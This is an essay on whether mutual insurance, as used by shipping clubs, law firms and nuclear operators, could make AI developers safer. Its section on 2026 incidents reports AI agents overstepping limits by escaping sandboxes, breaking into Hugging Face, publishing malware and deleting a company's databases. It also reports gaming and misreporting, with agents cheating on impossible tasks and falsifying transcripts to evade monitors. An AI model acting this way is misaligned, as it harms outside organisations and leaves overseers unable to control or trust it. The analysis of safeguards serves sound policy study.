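Suppose a shipping company has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that does $10 million of harm to other people. Victims can prove their case half the time, so the company's insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year. Better equipment would cost $80,000 a year and halve the chance of an accident. The equipment would prevent an average of $100,000 of harm a year but save the insurer only $50,000.

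The company could also keep vaguer records and contest every claim. If that cut the victims' chance of winning from a half to a quarter, the insurer would save the same $50,000. Lawyers might cost much less than the equipment, and the accidents would do just as much harm.

Hiding the cause of a fire doesn't reduce what a mill owner has to spend to rebuild, and his insurer wants to know the cause so that it can prevent the next fire. But when an accident harms outsiders, the insurer and the policyholder are on the same side of the lawsuit, and both save money if the victims can't find out what happened. Critics whom Trout cites say that insurers have encouraged policyholders to hide information.

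Mutual ownership does not solve this problem. If a mutual defeats a valid claim, the members keep the savings, just as they do when it prevents an accident.

Secrecy would also make it harder to learn from accidents. Nearly a hundred mills risked little when they told the Boston company what they paid for oil. But if a shipowner sends his insurer a frank report about a near miss, someone who later sues him may be able to use it as evidence.

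Insurers in shipping, law and nuclear power have had to work with these incentives for decades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a useful comparison because it pays only for its members' own losses.

| Insurer | Owners | What it pays for | What it checks | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection and indemnity clubs | Shipowners | Claims by crew, passengers, cargo owners and others | Ships, crew training and safety practices | Cover, or cover at the usual price |
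| Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society | Large American law firms | Malpractice claims by clients | Firms' management, procedures and past claims | Membership or renewal |
| American Nuclear Insurers | A pool of stock insurers | Claims by the public after a nuclear accident | Plants, through visiting engineers | Liability cover that operators must have by law |
| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited | Nuclear plant operators | Members' own property damage and outage costs | Fire protection, machinery and plant operation | Property and outage cover |

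### Shipowners' clubs

British shipowners founded the first protection club in 1855, a year after a new shipping law exposed them to claims for injured crew, passengers and other people's property. Ordinary marine insurers did not want these risks, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026), which proposes similar pools for AI. The shipowners therefore began to insure one another, including against injuries to their workers. Massachusetts mill owners also had mutuals at the time, but they had little reason to cover injuries to workers because the law made them pay for less of the harm.

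Today twelve clubs insure more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Shipowners sit on their boards, and professional managers handle the inspections, advice and claims. A member that neglects safety may have to pay more or lose its cover. The threat of losing cover is stronger than it was with a Factory mutual, because many countries require ships to carry this insurance, and a ship that no club will accept may have trouble trading.

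Afroze argues that the clubs avoid moral hazard because every member pays when one has a large loss. But in a large club, as in the Factory mutuals, a member bears very little of its own claim. The clubs also share claims above $10 million with one another, which makes each member's part even smaller. They therefore need inspections and the threat of refusing cover to make members careful.

Afroze says the clubs have made shipping substantially safer through standards for ship inspections, crew training and pollution response, but gives no accident figures. Radar, satellite navigation, international safety rules and government inspections in port have also made ships safer, and their effects would be hard to separate from the clubs'. Too few large ships are outside the clubs to form a good comparison group. Accident rates before and after club inspections would be better evidence, especially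 if some ships were inspected earlier than others for reasons unrelated to risk.

The clubs' members also have a reason to take care that does not depend on lawsuits, because a collision may sink the owner's ship as well as somebody else's. But an oil spill that fouls a harbour may do little damage to the ship, so the owner's incentive to prevent it depends much more on what the law makes him pay.

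### Law firms

Large American law firms founded the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society in 1979 to insure one another against malpractice claims. The society asks each firm to put a partner in charge of preventing claims, and its own lawyers advise members on problems such as conflicts of interest.

Some of this advice can help clients as well as insurers. If a lawyer promptly admits to missing a deadline, the firm may be able to repair the damage before the client loses anything. Other precautions mainly protect the firm. For example, a firm can state in its contract that it isn't giving tax advice. If the client then makes an expensive tax mistake, the firm may owe nothing, but the client still loses the money.

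A low number of malpractice claims would be weak evidence of better legal work, because many clients never discover their lawyers' mistakes and others settle privately. The mutual can also choose firms that already have good records, as Allen and his friends chose mills. Showing that membership reduces mistakes would require comparing the work of member firms with that of similar non-member firms, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

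Law firms also differ from most polluters in that the people they harm are usually their customers. Trout finds that insurance has less room to improve safety in such cases, because a business that harms its customers may lose them. A large company that loses confidence in its law firm can hire another. People who live near a nuclear plant have no such leverage over the operator. Trout thinks insurers can do more good where the harm is catastrophic and market pressure is weak.

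### Two kinds of nuclear insurer

American Nuclear Insurers covers what plant operators owe to the public after a nuclear accident. It is a pool of stock insurers, so the operators do not own it. Its engineers inspect the plants and recommend improvements. Since federal law requires operators of large reactors to buy this kind of cover, the pool could close a plant by refusing to insure it. That is too drastic a response to a minor fault, so the pool has to rely mostly on advice and premiums.

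The pool also returns part of the operators' premiums after about ten years if the industry's claims have been low. Stock insurers can evidently give money back for good results, much as the Factory mutuals did.

If claims from a nuclear accident exceed the private insurance, the Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Because the United States has about 95 reactors, the owner of one would pay about 1 percent of the shared bill, whether the accident happened at its own plant or someone else's. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, but little additional reason to improve its own plant.

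In a short blog post, Reddy argues that the threat of these payments helped persuade operators to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they inspect one another's plants. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania seems to have mattered more. Congress created the shared payments in 1975, but the operators founded the institute only in 1979, within months of the accident.

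That accident did far more financial damage inside the plant than outside it. Preventing it would have saved about $1 billion in cleanup costs, roughly fourteen times the $71 million or so that the liability insurers paid in claims and legal costs.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited covers the first kind of loss. Operators founded it in 1980 to pay for replacement electricity during long outages, and it later merged with another operators' mutual that insured the plants themselves. Of these four insurers, it is the closest modern counterpart to the Factory mutuals, because its members own it, its engineers inspect their plants, and it can demand extra premiums if losses are high.

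Hiding evidence from the neighbours doesn't reduce the damage to a member's reactor. A mutual that prevents fires and equipment failures inside nuclear plants therefore probably protects people outside them too, even though it doesn't insure their losses. That protection is incomplete, as it was at the Granite Mill. An evacuation plan could save many lives without reducing the damage to the plant, so a property insurer has little financial reason to pay for one.

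American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in 2000 than in 1980. This is better evidence than there is for ships or law firms, but it does not show how much either insurer contributed. Other possible causes include tighter federal rules after Three Mile Island, inspections by the operators' own institute, and the extra money plants made when they ran without interruption. Unplanned shutdowns are also only a rough guide to the risk of a serious accident.

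### What strict liability changes

Victims usually have to prove that whoever harmed them was careless, but under strict liability they have to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Trout concludes that strict liability works best with regulation by insurance, and that it also helps if the law makes a single party liable. Victims then don't have to work out which of several companies was responsible.

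In the shipping example, suppose strict liability raised the victims' chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent. The insurer would expect to pay $180,000 a year. The $80,000 equipment would save it $90,000, so it would now have a reason to insist on the equipment.

Strict liability could also make companies more willing to keep honest records. Under a negligence rule, an engineer's memo about a dangerous valve can prove that the company knew about the danger and did nothing. Under strict liability, the company generally has to pay for the accident with or without the memo, so it has less reason to discourage engineers from writing one. The memo could still hurt the company if it helped prove that the valve caused the accident, or if a court could award extra damages for recklessness.

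Defendants have a lot of room to contest causation. Nearly 2,000 people sued over injuries they blamed on radiation from Three Mile Island. The federal courts rejected their claims because the plaintiffs could not show they had received enough radiation to cause the injuries. They may have been wrong about the cause, but missing measurements could defeat a valid claim in the same way, even under strict liability.

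Workers' compensation applies the same idea. After Massachusetts adopted it in 1911, covered employers had to pay for most workplace injuries, whether or not they were at fault. An employer can still save money by discouraging workers from reporting injuries, but deaths are much harder to hide.

If the Pemberton's owners had owed $5,000 for each of the 90 people on the mayor's list, the total would have been $450,000, more than all the fire insurance on the mill. A mutual that insured that debt would have had good reason to ask about the iron columns and the extra machinery. The families could have claimed the money without waiting for a jury to decide whether the architect, the foundry or the owners were to blame.

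## Who would pay for a serious AI accident

A mill fire destroyed the owner's own looms and cloth. If an AI system shuts down a hospital's computers, the company that trained it still has its model, data centres and staff. Its losses depend mostly on whether the hospital sues, customers leave or legislators pass new rules. The company may also stop work while it finds out what went wrong.

### Losses so far

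In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied. According to EconoFact, the company was reportedly paying some of this from its own funds. The settlement shows that a developer can owe a large sum, but it is a poor guide to what an accident would cost, because the authors could list the books that were copied.

Other plaintiffs have less certain prospects. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) describes suits that seven families filed in November 2025, alleging that developers' chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. A Minnesota solar company wants more than $110 million from Google, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The company says Google's AI search summary invented a state lawsuit against it, which cost it $25 million in sales in 2024. Advocacy groups are also suing Anthropic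 and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Unless the developers lose or settle, these suits cost them mainly lawyers' fees.

Developers also voluntarily gave up working time in 2026. In August, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into another company's computers. In September it paused more training, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of a new model. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

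Anthropic's contracts give a rough idea of what a pause could cost. Its commitments to buy and lease computing exceed $70 billion over twelve months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, or about $1.3 billion a week. A pause that left a tenth of that capacity idle would waste around $135 million a week. The real cost might be lower, because a company that pauses training can still sell its existing models and use the idle computers to serve customers. But competitors may catch up during a pause, which could worry managers more than the computing bill.

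OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had delayed its stock market listing to deal with safety concerns. Investors had recently become less enthusiastic about AI shares, so safety may not have been the only reason.

There is little sign that accidents have hurt developers' standing with investors. Claude models had caused several security incidents by the time Anthropic sold shares in November 2026, and its prospectus included 93 pages on risks. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the expected $70 to $78, and the shares opened at $111.50. Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes this to stronger competing models, complaints about how one of Anthropic's models retained data, and possibly the time of year.

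### Losses that are still predictions

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, warned of larger losses. A serious incident involving any developer's AI could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, so the warning is little evidence of how likely this is. By October 2026 the White House had obtained only a voluntary agreement on controls.

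A shared reputation would be an important difference between AI developers and the mills. Cloth buyers had no reason to avoid one mill because another had burned down. If the public blames all AI developers for one company's accident, each has a reason to care about its competitors' safety even without shared insurance. But the company that causes the accident bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, so each company has too little reason to prevent its own accidents.

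Insurers that specialise in AI think the biggest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, gives this estimate without a calculation. The insurers have an interest in a high estimate because they sell protection against those liabilities.

### When a developer has to pay

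In the United States, victims can sue a developer mainly for negligence, which requires proving that its carelessness harmed them, or under product liability law, which requires proving that a defect in its product harmed them. A company can lose a product liability case even if it was careful. But when the alleged defect is in the design, many courts ask whether a safer design was practical, so much of the argument is about reasonable care, as in a negligence case.

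Nobody knows yet how well these rules fit AI agents. Anthropic told investors that it was legally unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Developers might claim protection under Section 230, a 1996 law that largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks the law may protect AI companies less than websites, because AI systems contribute to the content.

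Misuse makes causation harder to prove. Suppose a criminal uses a model to find a weakness in a water company's software and cuts off a town's supply. The developer could argue that the criminal caused the harm, that the water company should have fixed its software, and that another model would have given the same help. The town could reply that the developer should have foreseen the misuse and built better safeguards. If AI agents from several companies caused the harm together, the town might not be able to show whose agent was responsible. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for many harms of this kind unless the law changes.

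An agent that exceeds its instructions raises a different problem, because there may be no criminal to blame. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in autumn 2026 that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct agents. He also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result that nobody foresaw. If courts decide that the user should not be, victims will seek compensation from the developer.

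Developers can use contracts to limit what they owe customers, although Anthropic warned that its limits might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about agents. The people of the town have no contract with the developer, so those limits would not normally bind them.

### When damages exceed what the company is worth

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it might owe. Trout examined whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, while many startups, possibly including Anthropic, could not.

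Anthropic has since become much richer. On June 30, 2026 it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a $20 billion bill would have taken about 15 percent of it. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, nearly all of it for the company. But it has also committed to spend more than $450 billion on computing by 2030, so after a big enough accident, victims would be competing with suppliers for the same money.

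Victims are not paid in full when the damages exceed what the company can raise. The owners' incentive to prevent harm weakens at a different point, when the damages exceed the value of their shares, which is the most they can lose. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading, so its owners had a financial reason to avoid accidents that would cost far more than the cash it held. However, a disaster would also make it harder for the company to raise money for victims by selling more shares.

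The problem is more serious for smaller developers. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident, and could halve that chance by spending $60 million a year. This would save the public an average of $100 million a year, but it would save the company's owners only $25 million, so they would lose money on it.

Trout expected this to be the industry's main problem, but he came to think that the race for customers and overconfidence about rare disasters mattered more. He doubts that Altman or Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only his intuition, but the prospect of a large bill makes a company more careful only if its managers take the risk of an accident seriously.

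### Why insurance depends on liability

A draft report for California suggested that insurance could make AI companies account for the harm they might do to society. In their April 2025 response, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argue that insurance alone will not do this. A company that does not expect to pay for harming others has no reason to insure against it and too little reason to prevent it.

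Requiring AI developers to buy insurance gives them little financial reason to become safer if victims can rarely prove their claims. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, and a careless one has a 1 percent chance. If each had to pay in full for the accidents it caused, an insurer should charge them about $1 million and $10 million a year before expenses. If victims could prove only one case in a hundred, those premiums would fall to $10,000 and $100,000. Becoming as safe as the careful developer would then save the careless one $90,000 a year instead of $9 million.

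Weil and Arnold wanted the report to call for clear liability rules, especially for harm to people who do not use the product, because outsiders, unlike customers, cannot bargain over who bears a risk. They also opposed shielding companies from lawsuits in return for publishing safety information and hiring outside evaluators, because shielded companies would have less reason to do anything the rules did not require.

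Developers could also insure their own income against an outage, as nuclear operators do. This insurance would not depend on lawsuits, but it would protect outsiders only where the precautions that prevent outages also prevent harm to them.

### The insurance available by late 2026

Large developers already have ordinary business insurance. Their policies may cover faulty professional services, injuries and data breaches, but almost all exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit how much the insurer pays for any one mistake. If a data breach leads to fifty lawsuits and the limit is $5 million, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

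In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower (Insurance Journal, 2025). $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Policies made specifically for AI were smaller. In October 2026 Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offered up to $50 million for errors by AI models.

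Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in a widely used model. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across different kinds of insurance. Stock insurers also faced many claims at once after the Chicago fire of 1871.

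Some insurers are preparing to leave AI out of their ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The count overstates the change so far, because an insurer can file an exclusion without using it. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use the ones it had requested. In October 2026 the broker Marsh told leading insurers it would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions.

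The exclusions mainly threaten businesses that use AI, but those businesses might turn to the developer if their own insurers refuse to pay.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, have added explicit cover for AI. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers. In addition, many cyber policies are written for attacks by an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent used access it already had to delete a software company's databases and backups, and a policy that requires a break-in might not pay for such a loss.

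Some specialist policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. That would be a serious gap for Anthropic, which admits that developers cannot fully control any given output of their models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company said in its prospectus that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry might not be able to either.

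### Do developers want to be insured?

The mill owners wanted insurance and thought they were paying too much for it. AI developers may not want much more insurance than they already have.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He would benefit from that demand, so his claim alone is not enough to establish it. The companies do buy some insurance, partly because business customers expect it. A policy can also reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk. A small policy would be enough to satisfy customers and provide this reassurance, and a developer that wanted insurance only to reassure others would have little reason to choose the insurer with the strictest inspectors.

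Price is another obstacle. Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money that they lose if a specified AI disaster happens. They assume investors would lose an average of 2 percent of that money a year, but think investors would demand annual payments of 10 to 14 percent because the risk is so uncertain. At those rates, five developers each paying $10 million a year could get $350 million to $500 million of cover in total.

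At 12 percent, $500 million of cover would cost $600 million over ten years. Anthropic could have paid a $500 million claim with 0.4 percent of its cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it would have little reason to buy such protection. The Boston company's first members also paid in about six times what fires cost in an average year, but they got much of the difference back, whereas the bond investors would keep it. The mill owners' company could also check its prices against decades of fires, but nobody has the records to show whether 2 percent is too high or too low for AI.

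Insurance would also have to cost far more to influence a rich developer's decisions. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour, so the company would have taken in the $10 million for its share of the bonds in about eighty minutes. Even if careless developers had to pay ten times as much, they would pay far less than they would lose by delaying a model for a week.

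A rich developer might still want protection against a loss of $100 billion, which could threaten its survival. But insurers do not sell policies that large, and the developer could pay for the losses they do cover itself. Some people in the industry have asked the government to cover very large liabilities. If developers expect the government to agree, they will have less reason to pay for one another's accidents.

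Managers may care more about insurance that protects them personally. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested in October 2026 that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover executives if staff had reported a safety problem under the voluntary agreement. That might make executives act on the reports or make employees less willing to write them.

When OpenAI could not buy enough insurance, it discussed setting up a captive, an insurer that it would own and that would cover only OpenAI. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for internet risks, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek account of the Financial Times report. A captive can set money aside for claims, but the parent company still bears the whole loss unless the captive buys protection from larger insurers.

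A developer that insures itself through a captive, an insurer it owns, bears its own losses. It therefore has a reason to be careful, as did mill owners who carried the risk of their own picker rooms, but only about harm that victims could prove. A captive also gives competitors no stake in the developer's safety, so they have no reason to send inspectors.

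## Whether AI developers can be inspected, and against what standards

A mutual of AI developers would need to know what its inspectors should look for. The Factory mutuals learned this from their members' fires, and in 2026 AI developers had enough accidents to do the same.

### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another. Some escaped, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced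 the intrusion.

OpenAI let in investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

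Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, a Claude model had gained access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. In one run, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Meta and OpenAI also reported break-ins during tests with the same contractor, the Israeli company Irregular.

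A mill owner reported a fire because he wanted his insurer to pay for it, but people harmed by an AI model may not know that anything has happened. An insurer that waited for claims would have missed the incidents Anthropic found, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's accident prompted it to look, and neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

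Developers' records can be much better than the mutuals' were, provided somebody reads them. A fire often destroyed the evidence of how it began, whereas an AI test leaves a transcript of the model's actions and written reasoning. Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting its review. It could also count the runs in which nothing went wrong, which gives a rate of about one bad run in 23,500. But agents can tamper with transcripts. In roughly 7 percent of those that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified small parts, apparently as experiments.

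Public records are less complete. Irregular's review of what went wrong mentioned "several" incidents and "a handful" but gave no total, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The UK's AI Security Institute was more open about unauthorised activity in its own tests, naming the models, counting the incidents and giving the times when it detected them. The OECD's international incident register has an entry called *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), but it is an AI-written summary that combines incidents at three companies.

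California already requires certain developers to report specified critical safety incidents under a 2025 law, SB 53, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An insurer would also need to know what each incident cost. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a monetary figure for the damage when it described its accidents.

### Looking for a common cause

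OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack partly to the test. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many were impossible because the test's designers had misjudged which software flaws an attacker could use.

The agents looked for ways to cheat rather than give up. They soon worked out the answers, but their messages show that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

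Removing impossible tasks would be fairly easy, and OpenAI is also training models to report such tasks or stop safely. But the behaviour had begun before this test. In late May, during training, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 did not understand how significant this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI later found that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded some kinds of cheating, which became more frequent during the run.

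The outside investigators could not check that explanation. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and what OpenAI planned to do next.

Irregular looks like a common cause of the other accidents. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular ran the test environments for Anthropic's and Meta's incidents and for a separate one that OpenAI disclosed on August 4. Irregular did not run the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI. Anthropic called its incident a misunderstanding with Irregular and accepted that both companies could have checked more carefully.

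Broken lanterns caused fires in mills that had little else in common, whereas the three companies all used the same contractor, Irregular. What looks like a pattern across them could therefore be one mistake counted several times. Irregular argued that the cases came from a single test scenario and were not really separate. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of its three incidents involved a different scenario.

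In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape from a sandbox that the company had tested, so misconfiguration also fails to explain that attack. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that had been left open. Checking the connections before each test would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but probably not OpenAI's.

Both companies had switched off many of the safeguards they use for customers to measure what the models could do. Neither was watching the tests closely enough to stop a model that reached a real target. This combination is a better candidate for a common cause, although the evidence comes from only a few accidents, found by searching for a particular kind. A review of test transcripts would not reveal that a customer's agent had deleted a database, whereas Atkinson's table covered every kind of fire his company paid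 for.

### Is there a sprinkler for AI?

An automatic sprinkler works when nobody is in the building. Engineers can test it separately from the machinery below, buyers know what it costs, and fire records show how often it works. No AI safeguard yet has all these advantages, but three have some of them.

Better isolation is comparable to a fire wall. A sandbox with no route to the outside should contain a model whatever the model tries to do, and engineers can test it by trying to break out. The weak point at OpenAI was a service left within the agents' reach so they could install software, much like a belt hole in an otherwise sound mill floor.

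OpenAI is now building more isolated sandboxes and adding controls so that a single breach is not enough to give an agent internet access. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also promises regular automated security testing. This could eventually produce a measured failure rate, but the company's summary gives neither a rate nor a price.

Automatic monitoring is closer to a fire alarm. A second AI system reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and alerts staff to signs of trouble. OpenAI already monitored much of its training this way, but not these tests. The company found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

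That result is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from the investigation, so they may do less well with an unfamiliar failure. OpenAI also did not say how often the monitors raise false alarms. Staff still have to respond to alerts, and for the most severe ones OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It hopes to make some shutdowns fully automatic.

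AI agents can react to being monitored, whereas fire doesn't react to sprinklers. Some of OpenAI's agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and looked for ways to falsify or delete them. A monitor that works well on one model could therefore fail on a more capable one, even if the developer maintains it perfectly.

After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how readily a model would break into the computer systems around it. The most impressive measurement was that adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

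Even that protection might not be enough. Suppose 5 percent of agents would attack without it and 0.05 percent would attack with it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Among 20,000, about ten would still attack, and one agent alone set up the message board that 1,200 eventually used. OpenAI said only that the tendency "can" fall this much, so the usual reduction may be smaller.

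Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found, but it did not report testing this. Developers also have a reason to leave such safeguards off when testing what a model can do. Isolation and monitoring are more useful in those tests because they can limit damage without stopping the model from attempting the task.

AI developers have an advantage over the mill owners because they can run the same test thousands of times with a safeguard switched on and off, and an insurer could hire someone else to repeat it. Mill owners couldn't burn the same mill with and without sprinklers. Repeated tests would therefore be better evidence than the mutuals ever had for sprinklers, but they depend on access to the model. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and the outside investigators never got to run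 it.

### Who can enter, and what happens after a bad finding

The investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of what an outsider can see. Three investigators spent a total of six days there over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. When they found gaps in the data, they asked for more, and OpenAI supplied it. They took no fee, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

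The three investigators needed AI models because the transcripts were far too long for them to read themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators said that the report noted every removal important to their conclusions. They admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings. METR could publish what it found but could not penalise OpenAI for a bad finding, whereas a Factory mutual could refuse to renew a policy.

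In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators more regular access by committing to have them work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who stayed for months might notice a problem while it was still developing, but a company that admits them voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

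On September 29 the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. It provides for internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, the federal approach that the executives endorsed favours self-regulation over government oversight.

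California has gone further by passing laws about who may audit AI companies. Its main bill, SB 813, became law on September 9 as Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the same date. Six weeks earlier, in July, Weil (2026) wrote in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the bill had failed, referring to a version that would have protected approved developers from some lawsuits.

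SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organisations. An analysis for the California Assembly called them "effectively super-auditors" that could judge whether an AI system exceeded the minimum legal requirements. From January 1, 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from carrying out certain audits. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past year.

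Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, although an audit can help a company limit its liability. On September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. Even if the registration deadline is among them, registration will not be compulsory until about the beginning of 2028. His order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier developers.

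The standards are less developed than the rules for auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the audits will cover the controls a company needs to comply with state law. For frontier developers, that includes SB 53, which requires them to publish their own safety frameworks. An auditor might therefore spend much of its time checking whether a company had followed rules it wrote for itself. The mutuals' inspectors had more specific requirements, such as two sources of water and hose from an approved maker. OpenAI supported California's laws, but the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them, partly because national and international standards were still developing.

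*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a stronger incentive to accept inspection. Developers who volunteered for oversight by government-authorised private bodies would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Several such bodies would compete, using different standards and methods.

A developer that refused to fix a problem could presumably lose this protection from lawsuits, just as a mill owner could lose his insurance. But the protection is worth little to a company that expects to win those lawsuits anyway. If victims would otherwise have a good chance of winning, they lose a valuable right, and the public has to trust that the private body is strict enough to make up for that loss.

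Weil doubts that private verifiers would be strict with AI developers. Under most proposals for licensing such verifiers, developers would choose and pay the ones that certify them. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of securities could shop around for a favourable rating. A government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but it would need enough expertise to recognise them, and governments' lack of that expertise is a main reason for using private verifiers.

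Irregular's vague account of its accidents fits this concern, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all paying clients, but fear of lawsuits could also explain the vagueness. Weil prefers the early arrangement at Underwriters Laboratories, which tests product safety. Fire insurers backed the laboratory from 1894 because they would have to pay if dangerous electrical equipment burned down a building. The Factory mutuals had the same incentive to keep their own laboratory strict.

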